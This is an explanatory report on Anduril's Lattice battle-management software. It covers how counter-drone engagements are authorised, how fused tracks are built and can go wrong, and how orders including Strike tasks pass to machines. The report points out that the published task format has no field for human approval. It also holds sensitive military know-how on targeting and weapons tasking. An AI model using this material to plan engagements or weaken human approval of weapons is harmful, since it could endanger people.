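# Human supervision and engagement authority in Anduril's Lattice

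## What is Lattice, and what does a human "on the loop" do?

Lattice is the command-and-control software of Anduril Industries, an American arms company based in Costa Mesa, California, that Palmer Luckey and four partners founded in 2017. The software combines reports from radars, cameras and radio receivers into one picture of what is moving where, and sends orders to drones, jammers and weapons. Anduril markets it largely as a way to use fewer people. Defence Leaders, in *Anduril Launches Software to Manage Teams of Autonomous Systems*, relays the company's pitch of one human operator commanding teams of low-cost autonomous machines.

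The basic unit of the picture is the track, a running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. Sensor fusion combines several sensors' reports into one track for each object. Other companies' products can also connect to Lattice. *Building with Lattice*, Anduril's guide for programmers, describes apps, which people use to watch the picture and give orders; integrations, which link a sensor, a robot or another outside system to Lattice; and data services, which process the data in the background, for instance by matching tracks that belong to the same object.

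The operator's display depends on the app. In May 2023, Anduril showed reporters a simulation in which blips on a computer-generated battlefield represented the drones and the piloted aircraft (Defense One, 2023). Company executives said that a human would still oversee the mission. When the system is used to guard a site, it alerts operators to intruders on the ground or in the air and presents options for responding, according to Janes.

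The US military uses Lattice mainly against small drones. Joint Interagency Task Force 401, an Army-led body that the Pentagon set up in August 2025 to coordinate drone defence across the government, has chosen Lattice as its common command-and-control software. Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, made Lattice the central system in its Falcon Peak exercise at Yuma Proving Ground in September 2026. At least 20 vendors took part and had to feed their sensor data, radar tracks and targeting data directly into Lattice, as Vincent (2026) reported in *What’s unique about Northcom’s Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*.

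Lattice also underlies the Army's new general network, Next Generation Command and Control. In June, the Army put Anduril in charge of the network's common data layer, with Lattice and Palantir's Foundry software carrying the data, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). On 5 October, Anduril announced a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend the network, beginning with I Corps, which commands four divisions in the Pacific. The network's coverage is still incomplete. At a July test in the Mojave Desert, soldiers struggled with new drones that had no connection to the network, according to Lawrence's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026).

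The counter-drone work runs through a separate agreement, which the U.S. Army (2026) announced on 13 March. It combines more than 120 procurement actions into one ordering contract of up to ten years and $20 billion. The Army said the dollar figure is a maximum, not an obligated sum. "There's no money attached to it," Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, told reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards Anduril counter-drone task order* (2026). The Army's release did not mention Lattice, but the Pentagon's contract notice, reproduced in HigherGov's *W9128Z26DA001*, did. In the task force's announcement three days later, *Joint Interagency Task Force spearheads contract, unifies drone defenses*, Scher (2026) names Lattice as the common platform and gives as the reason that the services and agencies had counter-drone systems that worked poorly together.

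The first task order under the agreement, for counter-drone command and control, is worth $87 million, according to an Anduril release that COTS Journal reprinted as *IATF-401 Selects Lattice as Enterprise Tactical Command and Control Platform for C-UAS*. Neither the Army nor the task force gave the figure in its own release. A much smaller order followed in May, worth up to $4.761 million according to HigherGov's *W9128Z26DA001-W912CH26FA104*. It brings the task force the counter-drone functions of another Army programme. Lattice provides fire control for that programme, meaning the software that directs weapons at targets, so it does more than display a map. Who gives the order to fire is a separate question, which can be answered by following a single drone.

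### One drone, eight steps

Suppose a small quadcopter takes off a few kilometres from an American air base and heads for the runway. There are eight steps between a sensor first detecting it and the check that it has come down. At each step, a person, a program or a rule made long in advance could determine what happens next.

Detection comes first, when a radar, camera or radio receiver registers something above the background. Small drones are hard to detect because of their size, speed and altitude, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Department of Defense Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025). RBC-Ukraine's *Нацгвардія США боротиметься з дронами*, relaying the trade site Army Recognition, lists the Washington National Guard's new Anduril equipment: a long-range camera tower, a detector that screens out birds and other clutter, and a receiver that finds the radio signal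 between drone and pilot and locates both. Nobody on duty makes a decision at this stage, but someone decided earlier how birdlike a signal has to be before the detector discards it.

Tracking means linking successive detections of the same object. Radar plotters once did this by hand, but no one could do it for dozens of objects at once. Anduril's first surveillance towers fused detections on site to pick out suspected threats "independent of a human operator", according to *Lattice SDK core concepts*. This sorting is already a kind of decision, because the operator may never look at an object that the software classes as harmless.

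Classification then determines what the object is (a bird, a quadcopter, a light aircraft), and identification determines whose it is. The result of identification goes on the track as its disposition, a label such as friendly, hostile or unknown. Identification is much harder than classification, because the shape, motion and radio signal that mark an object as a quadcopter need not reveal whose side it is on. Bryan Stevens of the FBI said at the task force's summit in August that the drones soldiers face in the Middle East and those police face in New Jersey sometimes share airframes that anyone can buy online (Vincent, 2026, *One year in, America’s counter-drone task force*).

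A program, an operator or a headquarters could identify an aircraft. The program can apply a rule, such as treating anything inside the fence and absent from the flight schedule as hostile. The operator can study the video or call the control tower. Headquarters staff may know of a flight that is missing from the program's data and unknown to the operator.

The next step is selection, the choice of this track as the one to attack. The choice of an effector, which is anything that acts on a target, such as a jammer, interceptor drone, gun or missile, usually comes with it. Who makes the selection is central to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. RBC-Ukraine reports that Lattice rates the level of threat automatically, and Janes reports that it offers the operator options. The operator can still pick an option further down a list, but if she has only half a minute,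 she will probably start at the top.

Authorisation is permission to fire at the selected target. A person must give it, but may do so an hour or a month in advance, for a whole class of targets.

Engagement is the use of the effector against the target. In Lattice, an order to a machine is a task, a structured instruction with a field that records who or what created it. According to Anduril's *Tasks overview*, the creator may be an operator or an integration, so a task can begin without human action. That may not hold for a task to fire, since a particular weapon may require separate human approval.

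The last step is to assess whether the drone fell or the jammer only pushed it off course, and whether it needs a second shot. An operator can judge this from the video. If software judges it instead, and a miss leads straight to another attempt, one authorisation has covered two engagements.

Anduril gives a shorter list of steps in its release on the $87 million order, promising "detection, tracking, classification, and engagement of UAS threats in seconds" (UAS is the military abbreviation for drones). It leaves out identification, selection and authorisation, where human judgement would matter most, although elsewhere in the release it mentions identifying threats and "warfighters" who respond to them. The speed is the company's claim, not a test result.

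### What happens when the operator does nothing

People usually describe the human as in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop, but they use these phrases loosely. A good way to tell them apart is to ask what happens when the person does nothing, perhaps because she is distracted, is still studying the situation or has lost her connection. With a human in the loop, the system waits for approval, so the weapon does not fire. With a human on the loop, the system goes ahead unless someone vetoes the engagement, so the weapon fires. With the human out of the loop, the weapon also fires, but no one had the means to stop it.

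When the operator does nothing, a system with a human "on the loop" behaves the same as one with the human "out of the loop". The only difference is that an operator on the loop can veto an engagement if she acts in time. In an invented example, the base's radar picks up the quadcopter at 2,000 metres, flying at 25 metres a second, and the commander wants it down before it comes within 500 metres. The quadcopter covers the 1,500 metres between in 60 seconds. If the software needs 10 seconds to form and label the track, and an interceptor needs 20 to reach the target, the operator has 30 seconds to decide. If ten such drones arrive together, she has 3 seconds for each.

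The shortage has different effects under the two arrangements. Suppose the operator reaches a correct judgement in time on seven tracks out of ten and does nothing about the other three. If the system needs her approval to attack, three in ten hostile drones go unchallenged, but friendly aircraft mislabelled as hostile are safe because she either spots the mistake or never gives approval. If the system attacks unless she vetoes, it attacks every hostile drone, but also three in ten of the mislabelled friendly aircraft.

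A commander who expects a swarm therefore has a reason to prefer the veto, while one whose own helicopters share the sky has a reason to prefer approval. Anduril's publicity emphasizes swarms. In a November 2025 release, which Magazine Industry USA reposted as *Anduril Lattice is the U.S. Army's new battle command system* (2025), the company warned of hundreds of small drones "striking before human decision loops close". This is a sales argument, but the arithmetic behind it is sound enough. Such an attack would also leave less time for anyone to catch a false label.

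In practice, the human on the loop watches the tracks, checks the labels and looks out for engagements that shouldn't happen. Most of the time, the right response is to do nothing. This makes the job hard to supervise, because an operator who has checked a track and agrees with the software behaves exactly like one who hasn't looked. Automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) also makes operators less likely to look.

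### Permission in advance

Whichever arrangement is in force, someone must hold engagement authority, the right to order an engagement. It belongs to a named person or post, and an operator does not get it just by sitting at the screen. In air defence, a senior commander typically holds it for a whole area and may delegate it, down to the crew with the weapon if necessary.

The installation commander is a central figure at a base in the United States, but the rules for these commanders were confused for some time. The Pentagon's inspector general found that "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left critical installations exposed to drones. The Pentagon says its policy office and Joint Interagency Task Force 401 have since clarified the guidance to empower installation commanders. The department's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 Enhances Counter-UAS Capability* also describes wider powers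 against drones in the military zones along the Mexican border. In it, the task force's director, Brigadier General Matthew Ross, speaks of giving operators "the tools, training and permissions they need". Lattice is one of those tools, but a base could have it running perfectly and still have nobody on shift who is authorized to fire.

Rules of engagement are a commander's directives to whoever holds engagement authority. They set out the circumstances in which forces may open or continue fire and the limits they must observe. Weapons control status is a much shorter order, which an air defence commander can adjust as the situation changes. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a specific order from higher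 command.

If the quadcopter is labelled "unknown", it is a permissible target under weapons free but not under weapons tight. If it is labelled "hostile", it is permissible under both. The person or program that assigns the label therefore largely determines whether a shot is allowed. The weapons status does not determine who acts, though. Under weapons tight with a human on the loop, the system attacks every track labelled "hostile" unless the human stops it. With a human in the loop, the same status and label allow the human to approve an attack, but the system does not attack without that approval.

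A commander who delegates in advance combines these pieces in an order. For example, the order might let the shift leader jam small drones labelled hostile inside a set boundary from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. without asking, but require a call to the commander before launching an interceptor. The commander makes these decisions before anyone has seen the drone. Software can check the time, boundary, class and label. If a system does so and then proceeds on its own, the commander has authorised the action in advance, and the operator decides only whether to object.

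Besides asking whether Lattice keeps a human in the loop or on it, we have to ask the harder question of how much of the decision is left when the operator acts. Two operators may press the same button to approve the same shot. One has watched the video, doubted the label and phoned the tower. The other has accepted a track that the software found, classified, marked as hostile, put at the top of the list and paired with an interceptor. Both are in the loop, but the second has decided little beyond whether to trust the software.

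## How does Lattice build a track, and how can a fused track be wrong?

An operator who accepts a track marked hostile is relying on calculations that she can't see. Anduril publishes the format of the record that Lattice keeps for each object, because other companies need it to connect their equipment. Anduril's *Entities overview*, a guide for those companies' programmers, also mentions a "Lattice fusion engine" that correlates tracks from different sources, but it doesn't give the engine's formulas or settings. But the general method of fusion is decades old, and any such engine has to solve the same problems. The steps below are the textbook version, and how closely Lattice follows them is not public.

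### The textbook method

The quadcopter from earlier is, say, 2,000 metres from the radar and approaching at 25 metres a second. (The figures in this example are invented.) Each time the radar detects the quadcopter, it reports a time and a position, and the position is typically wrong by, say, 10 metres. Birds and clutter produce reports too, so a tracking program usually waits for several before it confirms a track. The manual for one such program, Awetomaton's *Object Tracking*, gives a default of three.

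Between reports, the program predicts where the object will be. The simplest assumption is that it keeps its speed and heading, which puts the quadcopter at 1,950 metres after two seconds. The quadcopter may have turned or slowed down, so the prediction has an error, which grows with the time since the last report. ARI, an applied research institute at the University of Illinois, uses this constant-velocity assumption in its tracking model and allows for uncertainty in both speed and heading. Suppose the prediction, like the radar, is typically wrong by 10 metres.

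A new report now arrives, at 1,960 metres. To find out whether it could come from the same object, the program divides the gap between report and prediction by the scatter it would expect:

d = |z − x| / √(P + R)

Here z is the reported position and x is the predicted one. P and R are the variances of the prediction and the report, and a variance is the square of the typical error. The gap is 10 metres and the expected scatter is √(100 + 100), or about 14 metres, so d is 0.7. The program compares d with a fixed limit called the distance gate. Awetomaton's default gate is 5, so the report passes. A report at 1,850 metres would have a d of about 7, and the program would have to match it to another track or start a new one. If several reports fall inside the same gate, the program needs another rule, such as choosing the set of matches with the smallest total distance.

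After a match, the program moves its estimate a fraction P / (P + R) of the way towards the report. Here the fraction is one half, so the new estimate is 1,955 metres, and its typical error falls to about 7 metres. With a better radar, whose typical error is 5 metres, the fraction would be 0.8 and the estimate 1,958 metres. Engineers call this cycle of predicting and correcting a Kalman filter, after Rudolf Kálmán, who published it in 1960.

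Many sensors run the whole cycle themselves and send out finished tracks. *What Is Track-Level Fusion?*, a tutorial from MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, says that people who buy a sensor with a built-in tracker may not have access to its raw data. The fusing program then has to compare tracks with other tracks. It applies much the same distance test, usually to velocity as well as position. If two tracks seem to belong to one object, it averages them, giving more weight to the more precise one. Two independent tracks that are each typically off by 10 metres combine into one that is typically off by about 7.

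Classification and identification draw on other evidence, such as size, speed, video and radio signals. For aircraft, this includes identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an aircraft answers a coded radio query to show that it is friendly. A program may apply fixed rules to this evidence or estimate probabilities from it. It can locate an object correctly and still be wrong about what it is, as when a Patriot battery classified a British jet as an incoming missile in 2003.

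### The record that Lattice keeps

Anduril calls each record an entity. Every entity needs an identifier, a flag that shows whether it is live, an expiry time and the name of the integration that created it. A track also needs a location and a component called milView, which holds the track's disposition, nationality and environment (such as air, land or sea surface).

Anduril's 2025 reference page *Entity* lists six dispositions: unknown, friendly, hostile, suspicious, assumed friendly and neutral. The disposition determines the frame and colour of the object's icon on the map, so it is among the first things an operator sees.

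In this list, "unknown" has the value zero. In Protobuf, one of the data formats that Anduril uses, a program also reads zero when nobody has set the field. The US military's symbol standard uses "pending" for a track that nobody has evaluated and "unknown" for one that somebody evaluated without reaching an answer. Lattice's list has no "pending", although the record has a separate field for a standard military symbol. Weapons free permits fire at unknown tracks, so it would be useful for a supervisor to know whether anyone has evaluated an "unknown" track.

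The disposition also comes without a measure of confidence. Anduril's *GetEntity* shows a full sample record, with fields for the uncertainty of the position, the quality of the track and even confidence in the identity of a radio emitter. The only fields alongside the disposition are the environment and the nationality. An integration could store a probability elsewhere and use it to choose the label, but a hostile label that barely passed the threshold would look the same as one that was beyond doubt.

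When Lattice correlates several tracks, it keeps the separate records and links them. One track becomes the primary and represents the set, while the others become secondaries. Lattice also records who or what made each link and whether it was manual or automated. If an operator decides that two linked tracks are different objects, she can separate them, and Lattice keeps a record of the separation so that the automatic correlator doesn't join them again.

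The 2025 reference also gives rules for conflicting decisions to link or separate tracks. A manual decision outranks an automated one of the same scope. But Lattice runs on a network of computers, or nodes, and a local decision always outranks a global one, whether a person or a program made it, because a node that has lost its connection needs to be able to act on what it sees. An operator is therefore unlikely to have in mind that an automated merge that applies only on one node can survive there even after an operator elsewhere has separated the tracks for the whole network.

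Operators can also correct labels by setting an override, which puts a new value in place of the original but leaves the source data unchanged. According to Anduril's *Publish entity*, only the integration that publishes a record may edit it directly, so even the operator's own display may not. In the 2025 reference, operators can override disposition, nationality and type, but not position. In an example from Anduril's *Override entity components*, a surveillance tower publishes a track as unknown, and an operator following her unit's procedures concludes that it is suspect and changes the label.

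According to Anduril's *OverrideEntity*, any authorised user or service can set an override, so it need not come from a person, and whoever sets one is asserting that they are "certain of the change and the truth behind it". The field has no setting to mark a change as uncertain. Lattice sends the override to every node, and if two nodes change the same field at the same time, it keeps the later change. The record keeps the source of only the latest override.

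These rules come from 2025 documentation and may have changed since. The current sample record still has the fields for correlation, separation, disposition and overrides under the same names. Anduril's changelog for programmers lists no change to them, though it mentions some fixes without describing them. Outside confirmation comes from Elastic, a search-software company whose integration collects Lattice's data. The integration, which Elastic tested against version 4.0.0 of Anduril's toolkit, reads the same disposition field and uses the values for hostile and suspicious. These sources don't include data on how often the labels are right.

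### How a track goes wrong

The distance gate forces a compromise. If it is too wide, the program will merge two objects into one track, such as the quadcopter and a friendly helicopter flying close to it. One of them then disappears from the map, and the other's label covers both. If that label is "friendly", the drone gets through, and if it is "hostile", an interceptor may fly at the helicopter's position. Lattice's record allows one track to represent several objects, with upper and lower estimates of their number, but this helps only if a sensor or program has detected more than one.

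If the gate is too narrow, one object splits into two tracks, and a commander may fire two interceptors at one drone. It is worse when a friendly aircraft's transponder supplies one track and the radar supplies another. Unless the program joins them, the radar track looks like a second aircraft that doesn't identify itself. No gate setting avoids both errors, and the best compromise depends on how crowded the sky is.

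Crossing paths can cause a less visible error. Suppose the helicopter and the quadcopter pass within 20 metres of each other. With an expected scatter of 14 metres, each report lies well inside both gates, and the program may assign each one to the wrong track. If it does, the track labelled "friendly" then follows the quadcopter and the one labelled "hostile" follows the helicopter. Both positions are still accurate, and both tracks may have excellent quality scores. A good motion model lowers the risk, because the two aircraft usually differ in speed and heading. A fresh IFF reply can expose the swap, but until then the operator has little reason to suspect it.

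Old data can mislead in a similar way. At 25 metres a second, the quadcopter moves 250 metres in ten seconds. The record includes the time of the last measurement, so an app can warn that a track is old, and an expiry time, after which Lattice deletes the track. In Anduril's sample record, the expiry comes five minutes after creation, in which time the quadcopter could fly 7.5 kilometres. That is only a sample, and an integration that updates a track constantly would keep moving the expiry forward, but it shows that a track can still be live in Lattice when its last measurement is minutes old. Lattice accepts an update only if its source time is later than the one on record. This stops a delayed message from replacing a newer one, but the display then depends on the accuracy of each sensor's clock.

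Labels also go out of date. Each node reapplies an operator's override whenever the underlying record changes. If an operator marks a track as hostile and the sensor later identifies it as friendly, the track stays labeled hostile until somebody removes the override. This rule is sensible when the operator is right, but it hides the sensor's correction when the operator's label fit only the earlier evidence.

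A network then spreads whatever label it has. Seapower's *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026), a reprinted press release, describes a sonar that picked up an underwater vehicle and passed the track to Anduril's Seabed Sentry, which sent it on to Lattice. Seconds later, the track reached an operator who could act on it through the Navy's own command-and-control system. The company presents this speed as an achievement, which it is when the track is correct, but a wrong track would travel just as fast, and the last operator in the chain may never have seen the sonar data. Elastic suggests setting alerts for tracks that Lattice marks as hostile or suspicious, so a mistaken label can also trigger alerts in software that has no sensors. People tend to trust an identity once it is on the screen, and when several screens show the same one, they may take that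 as confirmation.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Iran Air Flight 655 had left Bandar Abbas about seven minutes earlier on a scheduled flight to Dubai. Iranian military aircraft used the same airport. The cruiser's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner and exchanged tracks with other American ships over a data link.

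According to the official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the *Vincennes* first numbered the track 4474. A nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had given the same aircraft the number 4131. Once the system had matched the two tracks, it kept 4131 and dropped 4474. The fusion was correct, since both tracks were for the same aircraft, but anyone in the crowded control room who had been following 4474 had to notice that it had become 4131.

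Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma, in a 2001 study of data quality in two disasters, argued that the old number then became misleading because the system reassigned it to a distant military aircraft. Anyone who called up 4474 would have read the altitude and speed of the wrong plane. This could explain why crew members reported that the airliner was descending towards the ship when the ship's recordings show that it was climbing. The inquiry had instead found that Aegis worked as designed, and that stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part in the false reports. The two explanations are compatible, since a crew under stress is less likely to notice a changed number.

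The inquiry found a second mismatch, in the evidence of identity. The airliner's transponder was sending a civilian code, but an operator reported a military reply of a kind that the crew associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. According to the inquiry, the most likely explanation was that the operator had left the range gate of his IFF equipment at Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew on. The equipment could then have picked up a genuine reply from a military aircraft at the airport.

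Lattice is less likely to reuse an identifier by accident, because its identifiers can be globally unique strings. These are impractical to read aloud over a radio, however, so operators will probably use short names or numbers, which can repeat. The other half of the problem remains, because when Lattice correlates two tracks, the primary represents both, and an operator who was watching the secondary has to know that it is now part of the primary.

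### The same evidence counted twice

In all these cases, a report or a label ends up on the wrong object or stays there too long. A fused track can also be wrong because the program counts a report twice, even if every report is on the right object.

Suppose there are 100 harmless objects near the base for every hostile one, so the prior odds that a new object is hostile are 1 to 100. Suppose also that each sensor report is ten times as likely if the object is hostile as if it is harmless. By Bayes' rule, each independent report multiplies the odds by 10. After the first report the odds are 1 to 10, a probability of 9%. After the second they are 1 to 1, or 50%, and after the third they are 10 to 1, or 91%.

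Now suppose the third report only repeats the second. A camera tower reports the object, a program at headquarters copies the tower's report into its own track, and the base receives both. The copy contains no new observation, so the true odds are still 1 to 1. A program that treats the copy as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 10 anyway, and the screen shows 91%.

A commander who attacks objects displayed at 91% expects to be wrong about one time in eleven, but when a repeated report produced that figure, he is wrong half the time. The effect on a simple label may be greater. If the program marks an object as hostile at 90%, the copy alone changes the label to hostile, and crews under weapons tight are then allowed to fire. The error can grow in a network where nodes send their conclusions back to one another. If the same report comes round two more times, the displayed odds rise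 to 1,000 to 1, although no sensor has looked at the object again.

Double counting also affects positions. Two independent tracks that are each wrong by 10 metres combine into one that is wrong by 7. If the second is a copy of the first, the combined track is still wrong by 10 metres, but the program calculates an error of 7. The track's gate is then too narrow for the real error, so the next genuine report is more likely to fall outside it and cause a split by starting a second track.

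### What independent sensors add

None of this is a good reason to go back to separate screens, because without fusion the operator has to decide which radar blip goes with which camera image. Ten drones seen by three sensors make 30 marks on her displays. In the earlier example she had 30 seconds for the whole group, so she would have one second to match each mark and no time left to decide whether to fire.

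Combining independent sensors also reduces errors, often by a lot. Suppose a radar mistakes one bird in ten for a drone, and a camera does the same. If their errors are independent and the program requires both to agree, it mistakes only one bird in a hundred for a drone. But it also misses more real drones, because if each sensor recognises 90% of them, both together recognise only 81%. A program can do better by weighting the evidence, so that a clear video image counts for more than a doubtful radar return. The sensors also make up for each other's weaknesses. A radar measures distance well and works in fog, while a camera shows shape.

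The real size of this gain depends on how independent the errors are. Two cameras in the same fog will fail together. Two classifiers trained on the same images may also fail together, even in different towers and on different companies' hardware. Counting sensors is therefore a poor way to judge how well supported a label is, and counting independent observations would be better.

Lattice's provenance component can hold the name of the integration, the type of data, an identifier from the source and the time of the source's last update. If a copied track keeps these details, a program can recognise the copy and ignore it. Correlation links also preserve the list of tracks behind the primary. But a program that computes a new track from several inputs may publish it under its own name, which makes the original sources harder to trace. Overrides can also be hard to trace. Suppose one operator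 marks a track as hostile and a second operator, relying on the first, sets the same label again. The record then shows only the second override, which looks to a third operator like one person's independent judgement.

Where a program can't trace the origin of its inputs, it can still combine them cautiously. Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed in 1997, is a method for merging two estimates when nobody knows how much evidence they share. In one dimension, the combined variance P follows from the two original variances:

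1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

The program chooses the weight w, between 0 and 1, that makes P as small as possible. If two tracks each have an error of 10 metres, both variances are 100, and P is 100 whatever the weight. The program therefore reports an error of 10 metres, which is right if one track is a copy of the other. As long as neither input's error is understated, the combined error is never understated either, however much information the two tracks share.

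The same caution works for labels. If two nodes each estimate 1-to-1 odds that an object is hostile, and they may have used the same reports, a weighted geometric average of their odds is still 1 to 1.

The drawback is that the method overstates the error when the two tracks are independent. In this example, the error would be 7 metres, but the program would still report 10. Engineers will want the smaller estimate if they trust the provenance data and will otherwise accept the larger one. Anduril's guide doesn't specify which approach the Lattice fusion engine takes. A customer could find out without seeing the code by sending the same track into a test system twice under two source names and checking whether the reported error shrinks.

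## How does Lattice turn an operator's order into tasks for machines?

Suppose the operator at the air base wants a camera drone to look at the quadcopter before anyone fires at it. Lattice sends her order to the camera drone as a task. Anduril publishes the format of tasks, as it does for tracks. Some of the documentation pages date from 2025, and others are current but undated, with sample code for version 5 of its toolkit. All of them describe how Anduril says connected software should behave, and the versions that military units use may differ.

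### From creation to completion

A machine must first publish a catalogue of the kinds of task it can perform. An operator can assign it only those, according to Anduril's *Define a task*. A camera drone with no strike task in its catalogue therefore can't receive one through Lattice. This safeguard limits the kind of action but not the target, so a drone that does list strike tasks could receive one against any track.

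In Lattice's own display, the operator picks a machine and a kind of task, sets the objective and presses "Execute Task", according to Anduril's *Integrate an agent*. A task's author can be a person or a program, and the sample code in Anduril's *Command agents and operate on tasks* shows an example of each. The task record described in Anduril's *Task*, a reference page from July 2025, also allows a team as author and has a field for the person or system the author is acting for. A planning program could therefore create a task on behalf of a named operator. The record keeps the original author's name unchanged and also names whoever last updated the task.

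These fields only partly identify the person responsible. In the samples, the program that sends the request also fills in the author, and the guides don't explain whether Lattice checks that name against the login. Anduril's *Create task*, as of September 2026, defines the author as an entity with "authority over this task" and lists the field as optional. This differs from engagement authority, because a shift leader's name on a strike task would suggest that she created it, but not that her commander had authorized her to.

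Operators can control a machine through configuration settings as well as tasks, according to Anduril's *Tasking overview*, so some commands may not create a task. If someone used a setting to switch a weapon to automatic fire, an investigator reading the list of tasks might not find out who did it.

The author assigns the task by entering the machine's identifier. The assignee is usually a machine, but Anduril also allows a group, a software service or a human. The task then moves through a series of statuses. The status names below come from the July 2025 reference and the current guide.

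| Status | Who sets it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `STATUS_CREATED` | Lattice | The task exists |
| `STATUS_SCHEDULED_IN_MANAGER` | Lattice | Lattice will send the task later |
| `STATUS_SENT` | Lattice | Lattice has sent the task but has no receipt |
| `STATUS_MACHINE_RECEIPT` | Machine | Some computer at the receiving end has responded |
| `STATUS_ACK` | Machine | The system that will do the work has acknowledged the task |
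| `STATUS_WILCO` | Machine | The machine "will comply" |
| `STATUS_EXECUTING` | Machine | The work has begun |
| `STATUS_DONE_OK` | Machine | The task ended in success |
| `STATUS_DONE_NOT_OK` | Lattice or machine | The task ended without success |

Anduril's *Create task* page gives a new task's initial status as created, while its *CreateTask* page, which documents a second programming interface, gives it as sent. Machines can skip steps, as in one of Anduril's sample programs, which reports `STATUS_EXECUTING` as soon as a task arrives.

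None of the nine statuses records a human approval. The machine sends `STATUS_WILCO`, which could be mistaken for one. A machine can also reject a task by reporting `STATUS_DONE_NOT_OK` with the code `ERROR_CODE_REJECTED`. Anduril advises developers to check whether the machine can perform the task. A drone could reject a strike because the target is out of range, but this check wouldn't stop it from attacking a friendly helicopter within range.

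The machine also reports `STATUS_DONE_OK` itself. It may do so because its software calculates that it has met the objective, or because the operator asked it to finish. For a strike, the status doesn't prove that the weapon hit anything, and an older guide lists battle damage assessment as a separate kind of task.

The guides give steps for canceling a task but not for replacing one. The 2025 record does have a version number that rises when someone changes the order itself, as opposed to its status. An operator could cancel the old task and create a new one, but if she doesn't wait for the cancellation to take effect, the machine may briefly have two conflicting orders.

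### What a strike task contains

The older guide, Anduril's *Integrate with Lattice Tasking*, lists 19 kinds of task, with a sample of each. Several are for searching, such as AreaSearch and VolumeSearch. Investigate and VisualId send a machine for a closer look, Monitor keeps watch on an object, and Shadow follows it. Three can involve weapons: Strike, Smack and ReleasePayload. Strike and Smack share most of their fields, and the guide doesn't explain how they differ.

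The sample Strike task specifies a target, which may be a track or a point on the map. It also specifies the payload and quantity, the desired time of impact and the angle of approach. It has no field for an approval or an approver's name, and it doesn't require the target to have a particular disposition. Its "release constraint" only sets the minimum and maximum altitude for releasing the weapon. The general request that creates a task has no approval field either, and Anduril describes its constraints on delivery and execution as scheduling constraints.

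On the public evidence, whoever creates a task gives the order. When a person presses "Execute Task", the press can serve as the approval, but the published format does not require anyone to have approved a task that a program creates. That requirement could still exist elsewhere, such as in a second confirmation on the display, a lock on the weapon or a field in a private task definition.

By June 2025, Anduril's *Integrate with Lattice Tasking* no longer included the list and told developers to settle their task definitions with the company. Developers can now write their own definitions and publish them in an online registry. But Anduril's *Lattice Schema Registry* warns them not to store classified specifications there, and the registry isn't rated for material under ITAR, the American export rules for arms. The definitions for actual weapons are therefore probably private and kept elsewhere.

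### Approving a goal, a plan or each act

Lattice for Mission Autonomy is designed to let an operator set the mission while the software coordinates a mixed team of drones, so the operator doesn't have to steer each one. Anduril showed reporters a simulation of it in May 2023. The simulation is evidence of what Anduril intended, but not of how well the design works.

The task format can support this way of working. A task can have a parent, so a program can split a broad order into smaller, linked tasks. A single AreaSearch task can also have several participants, as well as zones that they must stay inside or keep out of. The 2025 record lists the machines actively working on a task and allows for machines that manage their own schedules and only report back to Lattice. According to Anduril's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Tasking*, the team behind this software works on both the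 ground side and the robots, so the work could be divided in either place. The guides don't explain how a planner chooses which machine does what, or when it must consult the operator.

Suppose an operator sends three drones to search a bay, and they find 12 boats that each need a closer look. That makes 15 tasks, three to search and 12 to investigate. If she approves only the goal, she makes one decision. If she approves the plan, she makes one decision about the drones' routes and perhaps another each time a boat changes the plan. If she approves each task, she makes 15 decisions. Approving every task is manageable over a long shift, but not when ten drones are attacking the base at once.

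An operator can give fewer approvals without losing control if each approved goal has a tight boundary, a time limit and no weapons, because these limits leave the software little room to do harm. Adding more approvals may not add control, because an operator who clicks through 15 requests may have stopped reading them by the tenth.

Now suppose her order was "watch this area and report boats". She draws the boundary, assigns the three drones and presses "Execute Task". A drone detects a boat, and its software publishes a new track labelled "unknown". A program then creates a VisualId task on her behalf, and the drone flies closer to film the boat. Nobody needs to approve this, because her original order covered looking and reporting. If the program has made a mistake, the drone will probably waste a flight or miss another boat.

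The boat then turns towards a pier and doesn't answer the radio. The commander says, "Stop that boat." "Stop" could mean following the boat until a patrol arrives or striking it, so the software can't treat the order as a continuation of the search. The operator should create a Strike task with the boat's track as its target only after someone with engagement authority has decided that the evidence about this boat justifies an attack and chosen the effector.

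The published definitions don't enforce this distinction. A VisualId task and a Strike task go through the same statuses, and a program could request either if the machine's catalogue lists it. The extra approval has to come from the display, the weapon's controls or the unit's orders.

An approval can also go out of date. Whoever creates a task can attach a copy of the target's record, and Lattice doesn't update that copy while the machine carries out the task. Suppose the target is labelled "hostile" in the copy, and an operator then recognises the target as a local fishing boat and changes its track to "neutral". The label in the copy stays "hostile". The machine can retrieve the current record from Lattice, but only if its maker has programmed it to do so.

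### When the radio link fails

Lattice sends tasks to a machine over a continuous data connection. It doesn't wait for the machine to acknowledge one task before sending the next, so if the connection drops unnoticed, the machine may miss a task. The operator would then see the task stuck at `STATUS_SENT`, or the code `ERROR_CODE_TIMEOUT` once Lattice stops waiting for a receipt.

The machine can detect a dropped connection by listening for heartbeats, short signals that Lattice sends at regular intervals. On one programming interface, the default interval is 30 seconds, and a developer can shorten it to one second. On the other, Lattice sends no heartbeats unless the developer asks for them. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 750 metres in 30 seconds, so it could travel far before its software detected a dropped connection.

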